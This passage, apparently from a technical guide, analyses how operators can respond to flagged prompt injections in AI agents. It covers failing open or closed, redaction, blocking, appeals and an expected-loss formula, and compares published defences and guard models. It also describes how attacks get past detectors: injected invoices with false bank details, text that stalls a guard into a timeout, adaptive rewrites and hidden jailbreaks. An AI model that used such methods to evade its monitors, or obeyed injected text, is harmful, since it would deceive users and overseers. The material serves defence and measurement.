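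Staying silent avoids giving the attacker these clues but leaves honest users confused, which is how Tom's operator lost twelve hours. A vague answer may be worse than no answer. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents that made retrieval systems give fluent replies with no useful content. This worked more than 79% of the time, while open refusals stayed below 15%. They argue that users would blame gaps in the source material and take longer to discover the attack, though they didn't test this on users. An operator who answers flagged requests with deliberately empty replies would create the same confusion.

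The operator can avoid much of this conflict by sending different information to different people:

| Recipient | What they receive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sender of the flagged text | A short notice that the software couldn't process the message, with a reference number and a way to reach a person | An honest sender can ask for help, and an attacker learns little about the detector |
| User of the agent | Which item the software held, why, and what remains undone | She can judge whether the result is complete |
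| Operator | The full text, source, score, threshold, detector version, response and the agent's earlier actions | Investigators can find the cause and correct mistakes |

With direct injection, the user wrote the injection, so the software has to show them the short notice. With indirect injection, the bookkeeper didn't write the invoice, so the software can show her everything.

Merge, a company that passes developers' requests on to AI models, separates the two kinds of information in a similar way. Its *Prompt injection protection* explains that a blocked request returns an error with a code for the reason, and that scores appear only if the developer's software asks for them. The developer then decides what the end user sees. Copying the scores into a public chat window would be a mistake.

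Keeping the notice short only slows an attacker down. Many detectors are open models that an attacker can study privately, and text that fools one may fool a related one. In tests by Zhang, Xiong and Mao, text designed to fool Llama Guard 3 also fooled Llama Guard 2 about two thirds of the time. Withholding details from the notice therefore doesn't justify causing much confusion among honest users.

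### When the detector gives no answer

A detector can also time out or be unavailable. The software fails open if it then lets the content or action through, and fails closed if it refuses. Merge fails open by default and sends requests to the model unscreened, but a project can choose a strict setting under which Merge rejects them with its own error code. OpenAI's guardrails library also fails open by default, while Claude Code fails closed.

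Failing open is understandable when many applications depend on a service, because a fault in the filter would otherwise stop them all. But an attacker may be able to cause the fault. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested text that makes a guard model reason for a very long time before giving a verdict. They gave an agent ten shopping tasks on a website they had built, and a guard model checked each action.

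Without an attack, the agent completed five of the ten tasks. When the attack delayed the guard and the software allowed any action after 30 seconds, the agent completed six, but in one task it submitted payment details with almost no review. When the software blocked actions after 30 seconds instead, it blocked 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks. Ten tasks are too few to show a meaningful difference between five and six, but the payment submission is still a serious failure.

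Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under any fixed timeout rule. That is true of a single rule for every action, but an operator can choose by action:

| Action | If the detector gives no answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or summarising for the user | Continue and label the item as unscreened | The user can correct a bad summary |
| Paying, sending email or deleting | Hold until a check succeeds or a person decides | These are hard to reverse |
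| Saving to long-term memory | Hold | An injection could return in later sessions |
| Sending an urgent alarm to a fixed recipient | Continue and tell a person | A delay may do more harm than a false alarm |
| Declaring a file safe | Report "unknown" and use another scanner | A missing verdict doesn't mean the file is clean |

The first row is safe only if the other rows hold. Once the agent has read an unscreened email, the software should treat the session as contaminated and check high-risk actions more strictly. An attacker who disables the detector can then delay the bookkeeper's payments but can't get any payment through without review.

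Delays can also spread to people who never received the attacker's text. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, several agents shared a guard model, and one agent's poisoned document occupied it for more than twelve minutes. The other agents waited about two minutes, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. In another test, the attack was in a software project's documentation, where it could slow every later session that opened the file, including other developers' sessions.

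### Keeping the response narrow

The simplest defence is to limit the response to the flagged item. The email tool should return each message separately, so that a flag on the thirteenth message withholds only that invoice. Software that reads web pages should score the article and each comment separately, and withhold only any flagged comment. It can also fetch each page in a separate process, as Tom's account suggests, so that if a page stops the process reading it, the agent keeps running.

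A response that affects more than the flagged text should require more evidence than suspicious wording, which any stranger can supply. Merge does something like this for retrieved content. It blocks when two text-based signals fire together, or when one fires and the model's tool calls also break their expected structure. The second condition is harder for an outsider to meet, because the text has to change what the model does. In the invoice run, the operator could hold the message as soon as the detector flags it, but end the run only if the agent also tries to send the statements.

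The operator also needs to limit how much disruption one source can cause. After several flags from one sender, the software can hold that sender's mail as a group and stop asking the bookkeeper about each message. It must first confirm who sent the mail, or an attacker could impersonate a supplier to get the supplier's real invoices held. Attackers can create new addresses for free, so unknown senders need a shared limit on the questions they can raise and the detector time they can use. If an item makes the detector time out twice, the software can set it aside. After any of these events, the software should remove the suspect text from saved conversations, or it will cause the same disruption in the next session.

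### Appeals and release

Some honest senders will keep triggering the detector because of what they write about. For example, a security consultant's invoice may describe the injection tests she ran. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests of several guard models on harmless prompts that contained words typical of injections. One model, Granite, flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Two other models flagged none, though this doesn't show whether they would catch real injections.

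The notice the consultant receives should give a contact at the firm who can release her invoice. A person should read her reply, because the agent's detector might flag that too. Whoever decides should release only that document and not exempt everything she sends in future, since an exemption would let an attacker's messages through if her account were hacked. After release, the software can still pass the invoice to an isolated reader, which limits the harm if the decision was wrong.

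Operators who get the same false alarm repeatedly may want a lasting exception. Merge lets an organisation list up to 50 text patterns for its screening to skip, and ignores patterns so broad that they match ordinary text. It also records the skipped passages for the operator to review. Screening will skip matching text from anyone, so a narrow pattern tied to one kind of document is safer than a common phrase.

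An appeal helps only if someone knows that the software held the document. The printing company whose page disappeared from the comparison won't complain, because nobody told it. The agent's user can ask for the page to be released only if the result names the missing company.

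## Choosing a response from probability, harm and cost

A flagged invoice may come from an attacker or from a security consultant describing her work, and the operator has to choose a response without knowing which. Letting a real injection through could expose the firm's bank statements, while holding a harmless invoice makes a supplier wait. To weigh these mistakes using decision theory, the operator estimates the loss from each response in both cases, multiplies each loss by the probability of that case, and adds the results. The best response has the smallest total.

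### The expected loss

The calculation needs five quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the flag is real.
- *H* is the harm done by a successful attack.
- *r* is the share of that harm that remains, on average, after the response. It allows for attacks that the model would have ignored anyway, so if the system only records the flag, *r* is the undefended attack success rate.
- *d* is the useful work lost if the flag is real.
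- *c* is the useful work lost if the flag is false. Here *c* is a cost, not the share of injections that a detector catches.

The expected loss from a response is

*p*·(*r*·*H* + *d*) + (1 − *p*)·*c*.

All the losses need a common unit, so 1 is the loss of the whole task, such as a payment run that the bookkeeper then has to do by hand. If the manual work takes £50 of her time, *H* = 10 means an attack that costs the firm £500, and *H* = 1,000 means one that costs £50,000.

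Now compare a milder response *a* with a stricter response *b*. The stricter one is better when

*p*·(*r_b*·*H* + *d_b*) + (1 − *p*)·*c_b* < *p*·(*r_a*·*H* + *d_a*) + (1 − *p*)·*c_a*.

Let *C* = *c_b* − *c_a*, the extra work that *b* loses on a false flag. Let *M* = (*r_a*·*H* + *d_a*) − (*r_b*·*H* + *d_b*), the loss that *b* avoids on a real one. The inequality becomes (1 − *p*)·*C* < *p*·*M*, so *b* is better whenever *p* exceeds

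*p\** = *C* / (*C* + *M*).

This threshold exists only if *C* and *M* are both above zero. If *M* is zero or negative, the stricter response saves nothing even on a real injection, and the milder one is better at every *p*. If *M* is positive and *C* isn't, the stricter response is always better.

*Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a similar rule for when an AI agent should hand a decision to a person. If a mistake costs four times as much as the person's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 25%. The rule assumes the person is always right, which is too generous for prompt injection, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved between 24% and 55% of unsafe requests. Asking the user therefore has an *r* above zero, like most other responses.

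### Thresholds at three levels of harm

The values in this example are invented, on the assumption that the undefended agent follows half of all injections and that "blocking" means ending the run.

| Response | *r* | *d* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Redaction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Blocking | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When *H* = 10, the loss on a real flag is 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 = 3.1 with marking and 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 = 1.2 with redaction, a difference of 1.9. On a false flag, the loss is 0.08 higher with redaction than with marking. Redaction is therefore better than marking when the probability that the flag is real is above 0.08 / (0.08 + 1.9), or about 4%. Compared with redaction, blocking lowers the loss by 0.2 on a real flag and raises it by 0.9 on a false one, so it is better only above 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%.

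| Harm of a successful attack | Marking beats recording above | Redaction beats marking above | Blocking beats redaction above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* = 5 | 2.2% | 8.2% | Never |
| *H* = 10 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 82% |
| *H* = 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.9% |

At *H* = 5, redaction loses 0.7 on a real flag, which is less than the 1 lost by blocking, which ends the run. Blocking is then a mistake even if the operator is certain that the flag is real. With these values, blocking can be the better choice only when *H* is above 8.

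Alerts from the detector assumed earlier are correct about 16% of the time if one message in 1,000 carries an injection, and about 2% of the time if one in 10,000 does. At *H* = 10, the operator should redact in the first case and mark in the second. At *H* = 1,000, the operator should block in both, because blocking is worthwhile even with about 110 false alarms for every real injection.

If the harm is large enough, the operator should take precautions with every message, whether or not the detector flags it. With one injection per 1,000 messages, a message that this detector passes has about a 0.005% chance of carrying one. At *H* = 10,000, marking a message is better than recording it when that chance is above 0.001%, so the operator should mark every message. The same reasoning supports sending all outside email through an isolated reader, if doing so loses little work.

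### Graded policies

The thresholds divide the possible values of *p* into bands, each with its own best response. Cloudflare suggests a simple version of this, blocking the most suspicious requests and challenging the next group. *DreamGuard* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's actions, returning "pass", "hold" or "block" before each one. It uses "hold" when the evidence is weak or when risk has built up over several steps.

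*Safety Sentry* (2026) uses three verdicts, "execute", "ask" and "refuse". It argues that guards with only two verdicts send every uncertain case to the user and so train users to approve alerts without thinking. The operator can make the guard more or less cautious by adjusting a single threshold by hand. Finding a good value for a new setting may take trial and error, but the formula can supply a starting point.

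The best response also depends on what the agent is about to do, because *H* changes from one action to the next. Suppose a message has a 2% chance of carrying an injection. While the agent only summarises the inbox, a successful attack produces a bad summary, and recording the flag may be enough. If the agent proposes to email a file outside the firm, *H* might be 1,000, and 2% is more than twice the threshold for blocking. Denying that email also loses much less work than ending the run, which lowers the threshold further. An operator can therefore use a mild response when text arrives and apply a stricter one if the agent attempts an irreversible action.

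*MAS-Guard* (2026), which covers multi-agent systems, can allow an event, give the agent feedback, ask the user to confirm, or block the event. If its checks disagree, it takes the most restrictive decision. This makes the outcome predictable and avoids adding another model to resolve disagreements, but it raises the false alarm rate. Five independent checks that each wrongly block 1% of harmless events would together block about 5% of them.

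A policy can also start with a mild response and move to a stricter one. In *OSGuard* (2026), as in the original design of Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can retry after a denial, but the run ends if the guard approves none of its proposals within a fixed number of tries. Repeated denials are evidence that something has taken over the agent, so *p* rises with each one and a stricter response becomes worthwhile.

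The software should choose the response, because models do it unreliably. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* leaves the choice between refusing and revising to the agent, and its feedback doesn't indicate how serious the problem is. DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on similar judgements in ordinary tasks, such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. Some models acted on their prediction when it was barely better than a coin toss, while others kept asking for help when they were very likely to be right. Telling one small model that a mistake cost four times as much as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Letting it reason as well raised that share to 78.8%. After being trained to calculate the expected cost explicitly, it chose correctly almost every time. A few lines of ordinary code can do the same arithmetic without training.

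### Combining responses

Two moderate responses combined can do better than one severe response. Suppose the software redacts the flagged passage and also suspends the email tool for the rest of the session, and that the suspension stops four fifths of the attacks that survive redaction and adds 0.05 to both *d* and *c*. The combination then has *r* = 0.02, *d* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.15. At *H* = 10, its loss on a real flag is 0.45, so ending the run is never better. At *H* = 1,000, ending the run is better only if the probability that the flag is real is above about 4%, compared with 0.9% for redaction alone.

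Multiplying the two shares of harm assumes that the responses fail independently. An injection that only changes an account number might get past both, because redaction may miss it and the attacker doesn't need the email tool.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found a gap of this kind in DRIFT, a defence that removes suspicious content and also checks the agent's actions. The removal step deleted the whole injection in 53% to 60% of the attacked texts it examined, and it cut a legitimate result in only 1% to 5% of runs. Used alone, the removal step fully removed 78% to 85% of one type of attack but only 26% to 34% of two others. When attacks of those two types got through, the agents followed them about as often as with no defence, roughly 11% to 14% of the time.

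The second layer then has to stop the attack. In the same tests, the only checks that blocked any attacked calls examined the details of the call, such as its arguments. Checks on whether the agent should be using a particular tool blocked none. For the bookkeeper, this favours checking the account number on each payment over checking whether the agent may make payments.

Some methods offer two responses without a rule for choosing between them. For example, Yu and colleagues' software can reject a suspicious tool output or clean it. The thresholds suggest cleaning it when the possible harm is modest and rejecting it when the harm could be severe.

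### Scores that are not probabilities

The formula needs the probability that a flag is real, but a detector's score usually isn't that probability. A score of 0.9 would be a probability only if 90% of the items with that score were injections. Even a detector that gives injections higher scores than harmless text may not meet that condition. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several detectors ranked prompts reasonably well but performed poorly when the operator could tolerate very few false alarms. It suggests that poor calibration, a mismatch between scores and real frequencies, may be the cause, but it doesn't include a dedicated test of this.

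Thresholds can also fail on text that differs from the text used to set them. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, attempts to make a model produce content it should refuse. One detector's thresholds allowed 5% false positives on a curated set of prompts. On prompts from real users, the same thresholds produced between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. An equally small sample of real prompts gave a better threshold, so the curated set's small size didn't explain the increase.

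An error of this size can change the best response. If the bookkeeper's detector flags 2.5% of harmless messages instead of 0.5%, the chance that a flag is real falls from 16% to less than 4%. At *H* = 10, marking is then slightly better than redaction. DiSorbo and Ju prove that, in their model, a constant bias in the estimated probability raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

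Because most traffic is harmless, a detector can look well calibrated on average while being confidently wrong about injections, where errors are most dangerous. *Confidently Wrong* found a detector like this. It also took injections that detectors had confidently missed and ran them against live models, and it reports that the detectors had let through most of the attacks that succeeded.

An operator can estimate *p* by reading a sample of flagged items in each score band and counting the real injections. If none of 100 flagged messages is real, the true share is probably below 3%. At *H* = 10, that is enough to choose marking over redaction. At *H* = 1,000, the sample is too small to rule out blocking, because 3% is still well above the threshold for it.

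### Attackers who adapt and values nobody has measured

The formula treats *p*, *H* and *r* as fixed, but an attacker can change all of them. If someone breaks into a supplier's mailbox, *p* suddenly rises for messages from that address. An attacker can also target the sessions where success is worth most. A value of *r* measured on published attacks may be far too low for an attacker who rewrites the injection until it works.

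The difference between two responses is particularly sensitive to *r*. If redaction leaves 0.3 of the harm instead of 0.1, it leaves as much harm as marking and loses more work, so it is never the better choice of the two.

Few studies measure *r* by itself. Tests of detectors usually evaluate only the score. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), for example, ran 2,000 attacks per model and recorded whether each model followed them, but it did not evaluate what a system should do with a flag. Tests of complete defences report one attack success rate, which combines injections that the detector missed with flagged ones that the response failed to stop.

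To measure *r* directly, one would apply each response to the same flagged attacks, with the same model, and count how many still succeeded. Repeating this with harmless text that the detector wrongly flagged would give *c*. Until someone does this for the operator's own kind of documents, the thresholds are most useful for finding choices that stay the same over a wide range of assumptions. For example, at *H* = 5, when a flag is real, redaction is better than ending the run as long as its *r* is below 0.16.

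### Rejecting and removing on the same tasks

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a platform that runs the same attacks and tasks against many defences, provides the widest comparison of responses. Geng also led the work on PISanitizer, one of the defences tested. The tests used 13 sets of tasks, including answering questions, summarising and completing code. The injected instructions were to insert a phishing link, promote a product, claim that the user's access had expired, or pretend that the system had failed.

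Some of the defences reject the whole input when they flag it, and the user gets a fixed message instead of an answer. Others remove the suspected injection and pass on the rest. The table gives averages over the 13 sets with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Utility is a score from 0 to 1. A direct attack states the attacker's request as it is. In an adaptive attack, another model rewrites the injection using feedback from the defence.

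| Defence | What it does | Utility, no attack | Utility, direct attack | Attack success, direct | Attack success, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.74 | 0.57 | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | Removes | 0.74 | 0.71 | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | Removes | 0.63 | 0.51 | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | Removes | 0.74 | 0.61 | 50% | 92% |
| PIGuard | Rejects | 0.72 | Not reported | 27% | 79% |
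| Prompt Guard | Rejects | 0.66 | Not reported | 30% | 92% |
| DataSentinel | Rejects | 0.55 | Not reported | 26% | 45% |
| AttentionTracker | Rejects | 0.15 | Not reported | 0% | 1% |

Against direct attacks, PISanitizer did better than any rejecting defence that left the model useful. It lost no utility on clean text and kept nearly all of it under attack. AttentionTracker stopped every direct attack but rejected so much harmless text that utility fell to 0.15.

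The team didn't report utility under attack for the defences that reject flagged inputs, because those inputs get no answer. *ChatInject* (2025), which tested two detectors with agents, also attributes part of the lost utility to the response to a detection, since a single flag removes the entire tool output and stalls the agent.

Neither kind of response reliably stopped the adaptive attack, which succeeded against PISanitizer in 86% of cases and against PIGuard in 79%. A case counts as a success if any of many rewrites worked, so these rates are higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Each defence also has its own way of finding injections, so the table can't show how much of the difference in results comes from the response.

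Removal was less reliable with agents. The team tested the same defences on agent benchmarks, using GPT-4o for the two shown in this table. Each cell gives utility under attack, then attack success.

| Defence | *AgentDojo* | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52, 42% | 0.56, 40% |
| PISanitizer | 0.63, 7% | 0.43, 7% |
| DataFilter | 0.68, 8% | 0.25, 3% |
| PromptArmor | 0.38, 6% | 0.06, 1% |

On AgentDojo, two of the three defences that remove suspected injections helped the agent complete more tasks. On AgentDyn, all three sharply reduced attack success, but the agent also completed fewer tasks, and with PromptArmor it could do almost nothing. Removing text can therefore disrupt an agent as much as ending its run. On a third benchmark, made of web pages, PISanitizer did not reduce attack success, which was 37% without it and 38% with it.

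### When the injected task resembles the user's

Most of the defences gave little protection when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's, even if the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Geng and colleagues tested this with questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. The attacker planted a document with a false answer, so the injection might contain no instruction.

| Defence | Attack success with planted false answers |
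|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| PISanitizer | 67% |
| DataFilter | 78% |
| PromptArmor | 82% |
| PIGuard | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 74% |
| DataSentinel | 44% |

AttentionTracker stopped nearly all of these attacks, but it answered none of the same questions correctly, even without an attack. Attacks still succeeded 58% of the time against SecAlign++, a model trained to resist injections.

The invoice that reads "Our bank details have changed" is an attack of this type. The bookkeeper wants the agent to take payment details from invoices, and the attacker supplies fraudulent ones. The message contains nothing for a detector to flag, so *p* looks low. A redaction rule that caught it would also delete genuine notices. Geng and colleagues conclude that defences need to check the content itself or limit what the system can do. In the payment run, the simplest such check is to compare the account number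 with the firm's records.

### Deleting the sentences that don't fit

Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, compare nine existing defences with their own, called SONAR. It uses a small model that judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. This model produces scores instead of text, so an injection can't make it carry out a task. SONAR works in four steps:

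1. It splits the document into sentences and scores how well each one fits the user's request.
2. It picks out the sentences that fit unusually badly compared with the rest of the document, or that read like commands.
3. It adds neighbouring sentences that also fit badly or are closely tied to the suspicious ones.
4. It deletes them all and joins up the rest in the original order.

Without the third step, the method deleted only the most suspicious sentences, and one type of attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 25.48% of the time, compared with 1.44% for the full method. For redaction, *r* therefore depends heavily on finding where the injection ends.

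On BIPIA, attacks succeeded 4.75% of the time on average with SONAR, and the model kept to the user's task 70.4% of the time. Code was the hardest material to defend, with attacks succeeding 15% of the time with SONAR and 36.5% with the next best defence.

Datta and colleagues argue for removing injected text because rejecting a 50-page financial report over one injected sentence gives the user nothing. In their results on another benchmark, DataSentinel refused every input, which reduced both attack success and its score on the users' tasks to zero.

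Unusually, SONAR deletes at least one sentence from every document, flagged or not. On clean text, this lowered the rate at which the model kept to the user's task by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points, or about four on average. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on *H*. Suppose one document in 1,000 carries an injection, and SONAR reduces attack success from 50% to 2%. Losing 0.04 of a task on every clean document is then justified only if a successful attack does more than about 80 times as much harm as losing the task.

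Datta and colleagues also wrote attacks against SONAR, and none succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. These did not include *PIArena*'s adaptive attack, which succeeded against PISanitizer 86% of the time. Independent researchers would need to run that attack on SONAR before anyone could rank it against the defences in *PIArena*.

One of the nine defences had a model paraphrase the document before the main model read it. It scored well because, in 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task itself, so nothing was left to mislead the main model. Most of the attacks counted as stopped had only moved to another model.

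### What a guard adds to the model's own refusals

Evaluators can also credit the wrong component when a system refuses an attack. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied models that accept images and text, protected by guard models that block harmful requests. The attacks were jailbreaks, not prompt injections. The guards return a fixed message when they block a request, so the team could count those blocks separately from the models' own refusals.

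With the same guard and the same models, the guard's share of all refusals varied enormously:

| What the guard could read | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the request appeared only in an image | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 41% to 45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

The third case can't happen in real use, because an attacker who hides a request doesn't also supply the plain version. It can happen in tests if the evaluation software passes the guard the wrong field. Zhang and colleagues point out that a published results table would look the same in all three cases.

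These shares count the refusals that each component issued, but they don't show how many of the blocked requests the model would have refused anyway. The team's tests without a guard are more useful for that. With the model InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 plainly written harmful requests, but attacks succeeded 5% of the time with or without the guard. With Pixtral, a model that was more vulnerable without a guard, it again blocked 81 of the 100, and attack success fell from 45% to 9%.

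A guard's false alarms don't decrease when the model behind it improves. Another guard, WildGuard, blocked all 100 harmful requests, which reduced attack success from 5% to zero on InternVL3 and from 45% to zero on Pixtral. It also refused 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, WildGuard is worth using on Pixtral when a successful attack does more than about 290 times as much harm as a needless refusal. On InternVL3, the threshold is about 2,600 times.

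The formula already allows for this, because *M* depends on the difference between two responses. In the worked example, the undefended agent followed half of all injections. Suppose a newer model follows only 1%, and marking and redaction still remove the same proportions of what remains. At *H* = 1,000, redaction is then the best response only above a probability of about 2% instead of 0.04%, and blocking only above about 43% instead of 0.9%. The latest Claude models followed an average of 0.09% of injections in Trajectory Labs' test, and at that rate ending the run would never be worthwhile at this level of harm. But the test used a fixed set of scenarios, and an attacker who adapts could raise the rate.

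An operator should therefore test each response by running the same attacks with it on and off, and repeat the test after changing models. A log of blocked requests can't replace this test, because it would contain the same 81 blocks for both InternVL3 and Pixtral.

### The responses side by side

The entries in this table assume the detector has raised a flag. All except those in the recording row combine measurements from different models and tests, so they give a rough order of magnitude, not a ranking.

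| Response | Security gained | Useful work lost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | None | None | Measuring false alarms before turning on another response |
| Refusing the request or ending the run | Complete for flagged text, unless the agent has already acted on it | The whole task, on real and false flags alike | Direct injection, and tasks where one successful attack would be disastrous |
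| Denying a single action | High when the action clearly departs from the user's request, low when only a detail changes | Usually a retry | Sending, paying and deleting |
| Withholding a document | Complete for that document | One document, and a wrong answer if nobody tells the user | Collections of separate items, with a notice and a way to release them |
| Redaction | High against published attacks for the best methods, low against adaptive ones | From almost nothing on plain text to most of an agent's tasks | Documents whose useful content doesn't include instructions |
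| Marking | Uncertain, and dependent on how well the model resists | Probably little | Doubtful flags on low-harm work |
| Isolated reader | High if the answers are narrow, though they can still be false | Tasks that need free text, and some extra cost | Extracting amounts, dates and categories |
| Restricting permissions | High for the tools removed, none for earlier actions | Any later step that needs those tools | Sessions in which the agent has already read the text |
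| Warning or asking the user | Partial, as people missed most attacks in HAT-Lab and approved many unsafe requests elsewhere | The user's time, and some harmless actions refused | Rare, high-harm actions that the user can check |
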